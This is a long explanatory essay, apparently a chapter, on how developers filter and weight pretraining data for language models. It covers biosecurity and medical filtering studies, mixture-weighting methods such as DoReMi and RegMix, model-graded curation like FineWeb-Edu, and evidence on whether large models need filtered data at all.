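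A gentler version of the filter sent the mid-training documents that the word list had caught to a classifier trained partly on examples labelled by experts. This version removed 4.96% of mid-training documents. Nearly half of the documents that the word list alone would have removed were acceptable by the classifier's standard. O'Brien and colleagues had chosen to remove too much rather than too little.

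O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the filtered and unfiltered text. On the harder version of the biosecurity test, where a model had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did about as well as chance. They showed no loss on tests outside biology. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over ten times as much as the post-training safeguards in the comparison.

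The filtered models still answered well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. Retraining a model and also giving it the passage defeated every defence they tried. The test questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, so the results don't directly measure how much a model would help someone build a weapon.

Removing whole documents discards a lot of harmless text if only a few sentences in each are dangerous. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping the rest of biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens in each page. In one version, the model still read those tokens but was not trained to predict them. In another, a placeholder replaced them. A page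 on the history of a hospital could then stay in the data without its passages on treatment.

Rathi and Radford measured the effect by asking how much less computing power an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text:

slowdown = computing power used by the filtered model / computing power an unfiltered model needs

The slowdown grew with model size. For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, it was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token filtering. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

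When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the models trained with token filtering to remove medical content learned to do so better than the unfiltered model. By contrast, models that had seen little abuse were bad at recognising it. This may be because a medical question is easy to spot from its subject, while recognising an insult takes experience of how people insult one another.

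A commercial example shows a much smaller effect. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese company Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with this material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. Despite the removal, the released version still did far better than the previous model, Kimi K3, which had solved 33.3%.

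This may not have been a change to pretraining. Maier (2026) concludes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its post-training. If so, Moonshot probably removed the material after the base model had learned a good deal about attacks, which would make the modest drop unsurprising. Even if not, a modest drop would be unsurprising because hacking draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep, whereas the biology test mostly required specific facts.

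### The arguments for and against removal

Supporters of removing harmful data argue that it is the only safeguard that leaves no harmful capability to recover. Rathi and Radford hold that once a base model has a capability, later training mostly hides it, and people keep finding ways to bring it back. O'Brien and colleagues add that an open-weight model can't be recalled once people have downloaded it, so a safeguard has to survive whatever they do to the model. O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining filtering with other defences.

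Critics of harm filters are mainly concerned about the people the filters disadvantage. Dodge and colleagues argue that removing text by and about minorities will make models work less well for them, in effect denying them some of the benefits of the technology. They also argue that a word's offensiveness depends on who uses it and why, which a word list can't account for. Stranisci and colleagues call the result "epistemic erasure", meaning that some people's experiences disappear from what models learn. Li and colleagues make a more practical objection, that developers should test whether removing bad data makes a better model rather than assume it does.

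Critics and supporters of filtering are mostly discussing different text. The critics' evidence is strongest against word lists and crude classifiers aimed at offensive language, which make many mistakes and are of doubtful benefit to the finished assistant, while the supporters' evidence is strongest for filtering narrow bodies of technical knowledge that few people need. It would be hard to defend C4's word list by citing the biosecurity results, or to reject a biosecurity filter because Shutterstock's list removed pages about same-sex marriage.

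Some people need the technical knowledge, though. A virologist may want help with the papers that a biosecurity filter removes. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company hosting a model on its own servers could train it without such material, then let trusted users connect the model to a database that contains it. Someone at the company would still have to decide whom to trust, but a researcher who was refused access would at least know and could complain.

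Better filters also make it easier to remove text for bad reasons. Rathi and Radford removed most of a model's medical knowledge and left neighbouring subjects intact, and their method would presumably work on any topic that a classifier can recognise. A government could require developers to remove accounts of a massacre, or a company could remove criticism of its products. If the model then gave vague answers on the subject, users couldn't easily tell whether someone had removed the text or little had ever been written.

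## Who sets the proportions of the mixture, and to what end?

After filtering, developers still have to choose how much each kind of text counts. They do this with mixture weights. If source k holds Nₖ tokens and the model trains on T tokens in total, a weight of aₖ means that training goes through that source

passes = aₖ × T / Nₖ

times. Giving a source more than its natural share of the corpus is called upsampling. A small source needs many passes to fill a large share, and *LinMix* (2026), which proposes a method for choosing weights, notes that returns diminish after a few passes.

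### The table OpenAI published for GPT-3

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed the weights for a model trained on 300 billion tokens.

| Source | Tokens available | Share of training | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 60% | 0.44 |
| Reddit-linked pages | 19 billion | 22% | 2.9 |
| First collection of books | 12 billion | 8% | 1.9 |
| Second collection of books | 55 billion | 8% | 0.43 |
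| English Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% | 3.4 |

Common Crawl contained 410 billion tokens and supplied 60% of the 300 billion used in training, so the model trained on each of its tokens 0.44 times on average. (The same calculation fits the other rows less exactly.) The model trained on each Wikipedia token 3.4 times on average, nearly eight times as often as on each Common Crawl token. If OpenAI had sampled in proportion to size, the Reddit-linked pages would have supplied about 4% of training instead of 22%.

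OpenAI set these weights by hand. According to *RegMix* (2024), OpenAI upsampled Wikipedia for its perceived high quality. The gap between the two book collections is harder to explain, since OpenAI didn't say what either contained.

Sometimes teams change the mixture for more mundane reasons. According to Marin's retrospective on its 8-billion-parameter model, the team trained mostly on DCLM's web text until that text began to run low, after 3.78 trillion tokens, and then mixed in text they considered better. When more computing time became available, the team switched to Nemotron-CC, a web dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, plus some code. They began the final phase, with another new mixture, because time was running out.

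### Why training loss can't choose the mixture

Developers cannot reliably choose a mixture by trying several and keeping the one with the lowest training loss, because changing the mixture also changes the text on which they measure that loss. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) therefore warns against comparing the training losses of two earlier Marin models. One of them trained on more code, which is easier to predict, so its loss was lower whether or not it was the better model. Minimising training loss alone would lead developers to choose the most predictable text available.

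Developers therefore need some other standard, and the main automatic methods differ in where they get it.

### DoReMi's worst-case objective

*DoReMi* (2023) takes its standard from the corpus itself, without naming any task the model should be good at. The method first trains a small reference model on a starting mixture, then trains a second model of the same size while adjusting the weights. It looks for the model that makes the following sum as small as possible when the weights are chosen to make it as large as possible:

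a₁(L₁ − R₁) + a₂(L₂ − R₂) + … + aₙ(Lₙ − Rₙ)

Lₖ is the second model's loss on source k, Rₖ is the reference model's, and the difference Lₖ − Rₖ is the excess loss. For any given model, the sum is largest when all the weight goes to the source with the largest excess loss, so the method favours models whose largest excess loss is small. Subtracting Rₖ keeps the method from giving much weight to text that is hard for every model to predict, such as lists of random serial numbers, because the loss on such text is high but the excess loss is small.

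During training, the software repeatedly multiplies each weight by e^(η × excess loss), where η sets the size of the adjustment, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. For example, if three sources start with a third each, their excess losses are 0.5, 0.1 and 0, and η is 1, the new weights are 44%, 29% and 27%. The final mixture is the average of the weights over the whole run, and the developer uses it to train the large model.

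In the original experiments, mixture weights from a 280-million-parameter model let an 8-billion-parameter model match the accuracy of one trained on the standard mixture in 2.6 times fewer steps. But the procedure can be unstable. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) explains that pretraining usually processes each text only once, so the losses are noisy and the weights swing widely. The method may have to process much of the corpus before the weights settle.

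DoReMi doesn't use a list of favoured tasks, but someone still has to divide the corpus into sources. If English and Gujarati web pages form one source, a model can do badly on Gujarati without raising that source's average loss much, and the method won't correct for it. If Gujarati is its own source, it might become the worst case and be given more weight.

The simplest method, stratified sampling, takes equal amounts from every group. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that no existing method consistently beat it on average perplexity on unseen text. But its proportions also depend on how the developer defines the groups. With law as one group and code as another, code gets half the training tokens, but if the developer makes each of ten programming languages a group, code gets ten-elevenths.

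### Predicting the best mixture from small models

Other methods start from a target, some text or test on which the developer wants the model to do well. DoGE, as *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes it, gives more weight to a source when training on it changes the model's parameters in a direction that also improves the target. The survey contrasts this with methods that predict the result of a mixture from many proxy runs, of which RegMix is the best known. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) sets out its steps:

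1. Draw many candidate mixtures at random.
2. Train a small model on each.
3. Record each model's result on the target, such as its loss on a chosen set of text.
4. Fit a regression f that predicts the result from the weights: result ≈ f(a₁, …, aₙ).
5. Search for the weights with the best predicted result, and train the large model on them.

RegMix trained 512 models of only a million parameters each on randomly drawn data mixtures. Such draws are not entirely neutral, because developers usually centre them on a starting mixture they have chosen.

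Developers also restrict the search in the last step. *LinMix* describes a cap that lets no source exceed κ times its natural share. A source that makes up Nₖ/N of the corpus then gets a weight of at most κNₖ/N, and putting this into the formula for passes gives a limit of κT/N for every source. The cap can matter as much as the target, as a made-up example shows. Suppose f is linear, the cap is twice the natural share, and the regression predicts these losses for a model trained on one topic alone:

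| Topic | Share of corpus | Loss on an exam | Loss on everyday reasoning | Weight if the exam is the target | Weight if everyday reasoning is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 20% | 1.0 | 1.3 | 40% | 0% |
| How-to guides | 30% | 1.2 | 1.0 | 60% | 60% |
| Personal blogs | 50% | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0% | 40% |

If the regression f is linear, the best mixture uses as much of the most useful topic as its cap allows, then moves to the next. Changing the test moves 40% of training from science to blogs. Keeping the exam but raising the cap to three times the natural share gives 60% science and 40% how-to guides. Real regressions are usually more complicated and rarely give such extreme answers, but their results also depend on the choice of test and cap.

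Some developers add a preference for their own first guess. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a search that in effect maximises

predicted score − λ × distance from the hand-made mixture

where λ is a number that sets how strongly the hand-made mixture holds the result back. The reason given is to avoid unrealistic shifts towards a few dominant sources. That is sensible, since a regression can be badly wrong about mixtures unlike any it was fitted on, but it means that part of the final mixture still comes from the developers' original judgment.

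RegMix also assumes that a mixture that does relatively well for a small model will do relatively well for a large one, which may not always hold. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) found that the best mixture changed with model size, and that larger models should get a larger share of text rich in general knowledge. *RegMix-D* (2026) questions the assumption that one mixture should last throughout training. It fits the regression to the whole course of each proxy run to predict a changing schedule of weights, and it did better than RegMix while using a quarter as many proxy models.

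### Marin's 200 buckets

Marin has documented how it chose the mixture for its largest model, which has 535 billion parameters and finished pretraining on 5 November 2026. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a plan for 18 trillion tokens, "including agentic, coding, and scientific data". Agentic data consists of records of models carrying out multi-step tasks, usually with software tools.

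The team began with 152 datasets whose licences are broadly permissive or whose creators explicitly allow training. Most of the tokens came from a few organisations, including NVIDIA and the Allen Institute for AI, so Marin inherited their filtering. After removing duplicates, the team deleted every document that shared an exact 13-word sequence with a benchmark, which removed 13.66 billion tokens. This step matters more when benchmarks also set the weights, because leaked answers would cause the regression to overweight the topics that happened to contain them. Marin had already found questions from the GSM8K benchmark in the late training data of its earlier 32-billion-parameter model.

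The team sorted the remaining documents with software that turns each one into a list of numbers representing its content. These lists fall into 5,000 clusters, which a table merges into 40 topics. Marin (2026) has published both the clusters and the table. A second model scores each document's quality and puts it in one of five bands, with separate cutoffs for code, prose and mathematics. Each combination of topic and quality band is a bucket, which makes 200 buckets in all.

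The team then trained just over 1,000 small models on different blends of the buckets and fitted a regression that predicts benchmark performance from the 200 weights. Held doesn't treat a low quality score as a reason to discard text, because a model in use will have to process plenty of messy writing. A low band can therefore receive some weight if that improves the predicted scores.

This procedure is much more systematic than OpenAI's in 2020, but it can only distinguish text that falls into different buckets. About 23 trillion tokens remained after the deletions, so the average bucket holds over 100 billion tokens from some 80 million documents. If local history shares a bucket with celebrity gossip, the two gain or lose weight together. There were also only about five proxy runs for every weight, so the estimate for any one bucket is probably rough.

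Pages on a subject that no benchmark covers, such as Gujarati poetry, gain weight in the mixture only if they improve the model's benchmark scores on other subjects or are grouped with pages that do.

People also intervened after training began. Dial's chart of the run marks both an update to the data mixture and a separate second phase of it. The mixture was therefore not just the output of one calculation, though some intervention was probably unavoidable in a run of about 80 days with a fixed deadline.

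### A different test gives a different mixture

The best mixture for Olmo 3 changed when the tests changed, and other studies have found the same. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorted web pages by topic and format, then looked for the best mixture for each of two benchmarks. The procedure favoured pages about science and technology for MMLU, a set of exam questions, and tutorials for HellaSwag, in which a model picks the right ending for a passage.

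Many of HellaSwag's passages come from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles, which explains the second result. The search for a mixture that improved "common sense" had to some extent found the kind of page the test came from.

*LinMix* reports separate mixtures for HellaSwag alone and for HellaSwag combined with PIQA, a test about everyday physical tasks, so adding even a similar test can require recalculating the mixture. The study of model size also optimised mixtures for mathematics, code, knowledge and a balance of the three, and its method got the best weighted score on each. *QuaDMix* (2025), which chooses weights and quality filters together, presents this dependence on the target tasks as useful, because developers can steer the data towards the tasks they care about.

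Developers can also optimise a mixture for subjects other than mathematics and code. *CLIMB* describes a method from NVIDIA that sorts text into clusters and searches for the best blend over several rounds of proxy runs. When its developers optimised for social-science questions, the model did 5% better than one trained on a random blend. Developers could use the same method to seek better coverage of history, law or a neglected language, if someone had written a suitable test.

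### Olmo 3's mixture and mid-training

The Allen Institute published the full mixture for Olmo 3, which shows how far priorities have moved since GPT-3.

| Source | Share of the main pretraining mixture |
|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 13.6% |
| Code | 6.9% |
| Web pages with mathematics | 2.6% |
| arXiv papers | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% |

Olmo 3 trained on about 2.5 billion tokens labelled as Wikipedia or Wikibooks. GPT-3 trained on roughly 10 billion tokens from Wikipedia, counting repeats, though its training run was one-twentieth as long. Wikipedia, the source OpenAI favoured most, makes up a negligible share of Olmo 3's stated mixture, far smaller than that of academic papers. Some Wikipedia text also reaches Olmo 3 through other websites that copy it.

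The small proxy models behind Olmo 3's mixture are too weak to solve most exam or programming problems. Developers get round this by measuring how surprising the model finds the correct answer. A talk published by Snorkel AI describes the method, which looks for the mixture with the lowest average bits per byte across the chosen tasks:

bits per byte = −log₂ p(correct answer | question) / length of the answer in bytes

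If a model gives an eight-byte answer a probability of 1/16, encoding the answer takes four bits, or 0.5 bits per byte. A better mixture lowers this number long before the model can produce the answer.

Averaging makes the choice of tasks decisive. The published result files from the Allen Institute's later mixing experiments, for example, include MMLU subjects such as professional medicine, accounting, astronomy and US foreign policy, programming problems in Bash, Swift and R, a set of science questions, and a reading comprehension test. These tasks reward exam knowledge and working code. The foreign-policy questions touch on contested matters, but they measure whether the model prefers the answer in the key, not which side of a dispute it takes when there is no key.

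A subject's weight in the average also depends on how many tests cover it. If each of MMLU's 57 subjects counts as a separate task, MMLU has 57 times the weight of a test that counts once.

For mid-training, Ettinger and colleagues relied more on trial and error. To test a dataset, they briefly trained a model on a mixture of half that dataset and half web pages, then compared it with a model trained further on web pages alone. They combined the promising datasets into full mixtures and compared these partly by how well the models did after some post-training. Code and mathematics each made up about a fifth of the final mixture. Mid-training comes just before a model learns to be an assistant, so developers can use it to prepare the model for the tests they will run on the assistant.

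### What other developers reveal

OpenAI published a table of GPT-3's training mixture in 2020, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 did not describe how the company built the dataset. Some developers that release their models' weights publish broad shares. Meta reported training Llama 3 on roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. The Laguna report likewise gives mixture weights for groups of data. These figures show a developer's broad priorities, but "general knowledge" could be mostly news or mostly product reviews.

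Readers of such a table also can't tell why the weights were chosen without knowing the target. The Laguna report is unusually clear that its mixture was tuned on coding-focused benchmarks, so a reader who sees a lot of code in it knows why. *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo* (Heineman, 2026) lists tracing a model's behaviour back to its pretraining data as one use of fully open models. Such tracing is much harder when the mixture is secret.

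### Is a benchmark better than a hunch?

The best argument for automatic weighting is that a benchmark makes the goal explicit and lets people check whether a mixture achieves it. OpenAI's view that Wikipedia deserved extra weight was plausible, but the table in the GPT-3 paper contains no evidence for it. RegMix tested a similar assumption and found that general web text was more strongly associated with good results on downstream tasks than Wikipedia was. Without those experiments, developers might have kept favouring Wikipedia out of habit.

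Optimising a mixture for a few tests can also improve a model's scores on others. In a small-scale experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, Laguna's optimised mixture raised scores by 15% to 48% over the hand-made mixture on the target benchmarks that the report lists. It also raised the score on LiveCodeBench by 39%, although the developers hadn't optimised for it. Because LiveCodeBench is another coding test, this is good evidence that the model became better at programming in general, but little evidence about whether it became worse at anything else.

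A stated target also makes disagreements easier to test. Marin has published the results of its proxy runs, so someone who thinks it emphasizes one benchmark too much can refit the regression with different priorities and see which mixture results. This takes very little compute, and nobody could have done it with GPT-3's mixture weights.

It works only for qualities that somebody measured, though. A critic who wanted to know which mixture best served Gujarati speakers would have to test the small models on Gujarati, or train new ones if the old ones weren't available. Political stances and conduct as an assistant are harder to test, because models small enough to train by the thousand can barely follow instructions, and their answers may not predict what a large model would do.

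## Can the human judgment be removed, by letting models choose or by not filtering?

Developers can try to reduce the role of human judgment by letting language models choose the text or by not filtering it, but neither approach has removed that judgment so far. People still write the model's instructions and pick the tests used to judge its choices, and an unfiltered corpus still depends on how someone crawled the web and extracted the text.

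### How FineWeb-Edu grades web pages

FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb, is a well-documented example of letting a model choose. Penedo and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. They wrote a prompt asking for a page's educational value on a scale from 0 to 5.
2. Llama 3 used the prompt to rate 460,000 random pages from one 2024 crawl.
3. They trained a small classifier on 410,000 of those ratings and tested it on the other 50,000.
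4. They ran the classifier on all of FineWeb, rounded its scores to whole numbers and kept every page with at least 3.

This reduced 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion.

Under the prompt, a page earns points one at a time. The first is for some basic information on an educational topic, even if the page also carries advertising. The third, which a page needs to be kept, is for text that is suitable for teaching and "introduces key concepts relevant to school curricula". The fifth is for text "devoid of any non-educational or complex content". A well-written film review or a worker's well-written account of going on strike could easily score below 3. Research papers may lose points for difficulty. Penedo and colleagues intended this, because they didn't want Llama 3 to favour highly technical pages.

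Compared with FineWeb, the filtered set has a larger share of pages on education, history and politics, and a smaller share on business, law, entertainment, travel and property. Penedo and colleagues also measured how well models trained on each dataset predicted other text. The table gives perplexity, where lower is better.

| Text to predict | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
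| Wikipedia on mathematics | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Wikipedia on nutrition | 10.1 | 8.5 |
| Wikipedia on arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets labelled white | 98.5 | 192.4 |
| Tweets labelled African American | 246.9 | 575.1 |

The filter made both groups' tweets much harder to predict, so most of that damage comes from losing informal writing in general. But the gap between the groups also widened, from 2.5 times to 3 times.

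In return, scores rose from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on the science test ARC. Penedo and colleagues chose the cutoff of 3 because it gave the best balance between scores on knowledge tests and scores on other tests such as HellaSwag. They therefore decided what to select for, which model to use, how strict to be and which results counted. Where the prompt is vague, Llama 3's judgment of what is "educational" comes from its training, which also depended on people's choices.

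### One English prompt for 35 languages

The same prompt has since been used as the standard for other languages. In *Judging Quality Across Languages*, Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) needed human ratings to test which models could rate pages in 35 European languages. They took 511 English pages that Llama 3 had already rated for FineWeb-Edu, 100 for each score from 0 to 4 and the only 11 that had scored 5. Fifteen people with backgrounds in computer science, English studies, physics and mathematics then rated the pages, with three people rating each page and the FineWeb-Edu prompt as their guidelines. Ali and colleagues trained them first because some had misunderstood the task in a pilot.

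At least two of the three raters agreed on 78.5% of the pages. The highest and lowest ratings were within two points of each other on 86% of pages and at least three points apart on the other 14%. On a scale from 0 to 5, a gap of three points or more means that the lowest rating is at most 2 and the highest is at least 3, which puts them on opposite sides of FineWeb-Edu's cutoff. So on these pages, one trained rater would have kept the page and another would have dropped it. The sample had far more high-scoring pages than the web does, so the share may be different on ordinary pages.

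Ali and colleagues had software translate the 511 pages into the other languages, and compared models' ratings of the translations with people's ratings of the originals. They selected three models to rate up to 500,000 web pages in each language, and used these ratings to train small classifiers that take little compute to run. The classifiers agreed well with the human ratings in most languages, but less well in Irish, Maltese and Basque. Filtering with the classifiers kept more text than FineWeb2's hand-written rules and produced better models.

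This shows that a classifier can rate a Maltese translation of an English page roughly as people rated the original. People rated only pages written in English, against an English description of what suits a school, so the result doesn't show whether Maltese teachers would choose the same pages from the Maltese web.

### Rewriting pages instead of dropping them

Filters like FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's remove about 90% of the data, which leaves too little for the longest training runs. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues) therefore combines several classifiers, relies less on hand-written rules and has a language model rephrase some of the text. According to NVIDIA's *Announcing Nemotron-CC*, the resulting dataset has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which a model wrote 1.9 trillion, or about 30%.

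People still choose the styles the model writes in. The documentation for NVIDIA's data software lists ready-made steps that turn a document into a condensed paraphrase, a textbook-style passage or a list of facts. NVIDIA's *Synthetic Data Generation* suggests paraphrasing low-quality text into "higher-quality Wikipedia-style prose". OpenAI had earlier used Wikipedia as a standard for selecting pages for GPT-3.

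Rewriting may help people whose pages a filter would reject, because it preserves some of what they know, though not how they write. If a fisherman describes a storm in dialect and a model rewrites the account as neutral prose, a model trained on the rewrite can learn about the storm but not the dialect.

### Curation from a written specification

*Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) describes a newer method in which a language model is given a page's raw code and a plain-language specification of useful training data. The model either writes out the training text or discards the page. From the same pool of Common Crawl pages, this produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's method and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's. Models trained on the result, with up to 2.9 billion parameters, needed up to 12.9% fewer bits per byte on two sets of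 tests.

A large model is too expensive to run on the whole web, so Liang trained a series of three small models to imitate it and used them to build Atlantic-CC, a dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens. The small models agreed with the large one on 94.6% of decisions to keep or discard a page. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how many pages the large model discards. If it discarded 90%, a program that discarded everything would agree with it 90% of the time. But the 1-billion- and 2.9-billion-parameter models did better still when trained on the small models' output, so the disagreements did not visibly hurt performance on these tests.

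The specification is the main human contribution here. It covers more than FineWeb-Edu's prompt did, because it governs which parts of a page count as text as well as which pages stay. But it is written in ordinary language, so a critic can dispute specific sentences in it.

### Can models write the rules too?

Mi, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *AI can Autonomously Evolve Pretraining Data Curation*, tried to automate writing the instructions. Their system, DataEvolve, works in rounds. One model reads 100 documents and lists their faults, and a second writes cleaning instructions to fix them. A third applies the instructions to 500 documents. A fourth compares 50 of the cleaned documents with the originals, scores each from 1 to 10 and suggests improvements. The second model then revises the best instructions so far.

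Mi and colleagues used models to list faults, write instructions and score the results. They ran 30 rounds for each of eight categories of text, then applied the highest-scoring instructions to 672 billion tokens, which left 504 billion. They do not mention anyone reviewing the final instructions. But people wrote the models' prompts, which included a definition of quality and a guide to scoring. People also chose the material, academic text on mathematics, computing, medicine and other technical subjects.

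The human-written definition of quality includes "Authentic human language, diverse in style and complexity". Yet the final instructions for one group of mathematics pages tell the cleaning model to delete greetings, slang and emojis and to "Maintain an academic, formal tone". The model that wrote these instructions may have based them on another part of its prompt, which described the pages as academic.

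Formal writing isn't always correct, as one of the paper's examples shows. A mathematics page contained two answers to a question, and the derivative in the second was missing a factor of two. The cleaning model tidied the wording and left the mistake, in keeping with an instruction not to alter the mathematics.

A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the cleaned text averaged 44.1 across 18 tests, compared with 40.2 for a model trained on the raw text. Nearly nine-tenths of the total gain came from four multiple-choice tests on which the raw-text model scored little better than guessing, so part of the gain may come from the model learning how to handle such questions. Scores fell on several tests that involve everyday situations, by 3.1 points on HellaSwag and less than a point on two others. Mi and colleagues suspect the cleaning removed too much conversational language.

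### Does a large enough model need a filter?

If every filter has such a bias, developers might do better without one. In their main experiment, Mohri and colleagues trained models on an unfiltered sample of Common Crawl, about 670 million tokens, and on five filtered versions of it, with filters ranging from a single rule to DCLM's full pipeline. Models across the whole study ranged from 15 million to 7 billion parameters. The researchers repeated the text many times in training because they wanted to find the best result each dataset could give, however much compute that took.

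For the smallest model, most of the filtered versions gave better results than the unfiltered text, no matter how long it trained. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on the unfiltered text than on any of the five filtered versions, and larger models did so sooner. With little computing power, the unfiltered text gave the worst results.

The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, which might have been too few for a fair test. Mohri and colleagues therefore increased that dataset to 100 million tokens, but the unfiltered text still produced better results with a large enough model and enough training.

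They then added junk, either random strings made from 10,000 invented words of three to eight letters or additional web pages with their words shuffled. The 15-million-parameter model got worse with either kind. The larger models came close to their original performance with the random strings and improved with the shuffled pages. After enough training, a 330-million-parameter model did better with twice as much shuffled text as real text than with the real text alone. Shuffling "The capital of France is Paris" still leaves "France" and "Paris" close together, so a model can learn that they are related.

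Mohri and colleagues explain the effect of size with a simplified mathematical model. Suppose the training text contains k separate patterns, with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σₖ, and the model has room for r of them. Its best strategy is to learn the strongest r, which leaves an error of

σ²ᵣ₊₁ + … + σ²ₖ

plus noise that no model could predict. If the strengths are 3, 2 and 1, a model with room for two patterns has an error of 1. If the pattern of strength 2 comes from junk, the model has spent half its room on junk and missed something useful. A model with room for three learns everything, so the junk costs it nothing.

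This only works if the model can tell the junk from the rest. A page stating that the capital of France is Copenhagen looks like any other page about capitals, and enough such pages would teach the model a falsehood. For a question with one right answer, the paper derives how much a filter reduces the loss:

improvement = −log(p + (1 − p) × w/c)

Here p is the share of relevant text that gives the right answer, and the filter keeps a share c of the right text and a share w of the wrong text. If 90% of the text is right and the filter keeps 40% of the right text and 20% of the wrong, the loss falls by 0.05. If it keeps 20% of the right text and 40% of the wrong, the loss rises by 0.10. When most of the text is already right, even a good filter can lower the loss only slightly, while a bad one can still raise it.

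Mohri and colleagues had a language model check web pages related to exam questions in astronomy, biology, medical genetics and world religions. In each subject, pages that supported the right answer outnumbered pages that contradicted it by more than ten to one.

### How much computing power would it take?

The sample in the main experiment was tiny, so Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger ones, testing only unfiltered text against text filtered with the full set of rules. For a 1-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text became the better training data after about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. With the largest sample, unfiltered text never became better for an 80-million-parameter model.

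They then extrapolated to a pool of 240 trillion tokens, using the standard estimate

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The forecast crossover is near 10³⁰ operations whether the forecast fixes the number of passes or the ratio of tokens to parameters. With four passes through the pool, the model would have about 170 trillion parameters, over 300 times as many as Marin's largest model.

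The paper estimates that the largest pretraining runs use about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so the crossover would take roughly 2,000 times as much computing power. It cites a 2025 model for this estimate, and the leading developers may well have used more since. It also cites a forecast of 10²⁹ operations by 2030, which would still be only a tenth of what the crossover would take.

The forecast is uncertain because the full pool is 24,000 times larger than the largest sample tested, and small samples contain few of the full pool's duplicates. The forecast also leaves out mixture weights, synthetic text and post-training. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important wherever computing power is limited, as it currently is everywhere.

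### Why a small filtered set won in German

Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026), in *Repetition over Diversity*, found that strict filtering helped a good deal. They first read samples from FineWeb-Edu and noticed that some low-scoring pages contained useful information but weren't written to teach. They therefore defined three standards for German text: coherence, information value and educational quality. They modelled only the last on FineWeb-Edu. About 5% of the 496 million German documents in FineWeb2 met all three standards.

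They trained 350-million-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, repeating the smaller sets to reach that total.

| Training text | Distinct tokens | Passes | Average over six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random German web pages | 100 billion | 1 | 34.4 |
| Coherent | 100 billion | 1 | 36.5 |
| Informative | 65 billion | 1.5 | 38.0 |
| Educational | 33 billion | 3.0 | 38.6 |
| All three | 28 billion | 3.6 | 39.2 |
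| Aleph Alpha's filtered set | 21 billion | 4.8 | 33.1 |

The last row shows an existing dataset that other researchers had filtered, and it did worse than random pages. Aynetdinov and colleagues blame the weaker models that its makers used as raters. If that explanation is right, whether filtering helps can depend on the choice of rater.

The German results are compatible with the case for no filter, because Mohri and colleagues looked for the best result with unlimited training, while Aynetdinov and colleagues fixed the amount of training, as real developers must. The German model that used random pages was trained on each page only once, and the crossover usually takes several passes. The random pages had also been filtered, since FineWeb2's makers had removed duplicates and text in other languages.

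### Is an unfiltered corpus free of judgment?

Even if the forecast is right, a developer who dropped every filter would still depend on other people's decisions. Common Crawl's ranking by links would determine which pages were available. Someone would also have to choose the software that extracts the text. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) found that this choice can change scores by up to 10 percentage points on a test about tables and 3 points on a programming test.

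Filters also shaped the evaluation. Mohri and colleagues judged their models mainly by how well they predicted three collections: the English part of C4, FineWeb-Edu, and a set of synthetic texts called Cosmopedia. C4 had been filtered with Google's rules and Shutterstock's word list, and FineWeb-Edu with Llama 3's ratings. The result is more impressive in one way, because models trained on unfiltered text did better even at predicting filtered text. But the comparison still measured how well models predicted the kind of text that earlier developers had chosen to keep.

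Dropping the filters would probably make a corpus more representative. Much of the restored text would be in other languages, and some would be informal writing or dialect. The study can't show how much their speakers would gain, because all three collections are in English. It also didn't test for harmful abilities, and a developer who kept everything would keep the biosecurity papers that some developers now deliberately remove.

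Held describes a middle course for Marin, which is to keep low-scoring text but use experiments to determine how much of it to use in training. People still defined the quality bands and chose the benchmarks.

The case for not filtering is weakest on contested questions. The formula for a filter's benefit applies only to questions with a right answer, such as "What is the capital of France?" People may not agree on whether a crowd was rioting or protesting, and in such cases the model just learns how often each word appears. If a developer filters nothing, the most widely reprinted account will influence the model most, regardless of why it was reprinted.

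## Which of these choices shape a model's values most?

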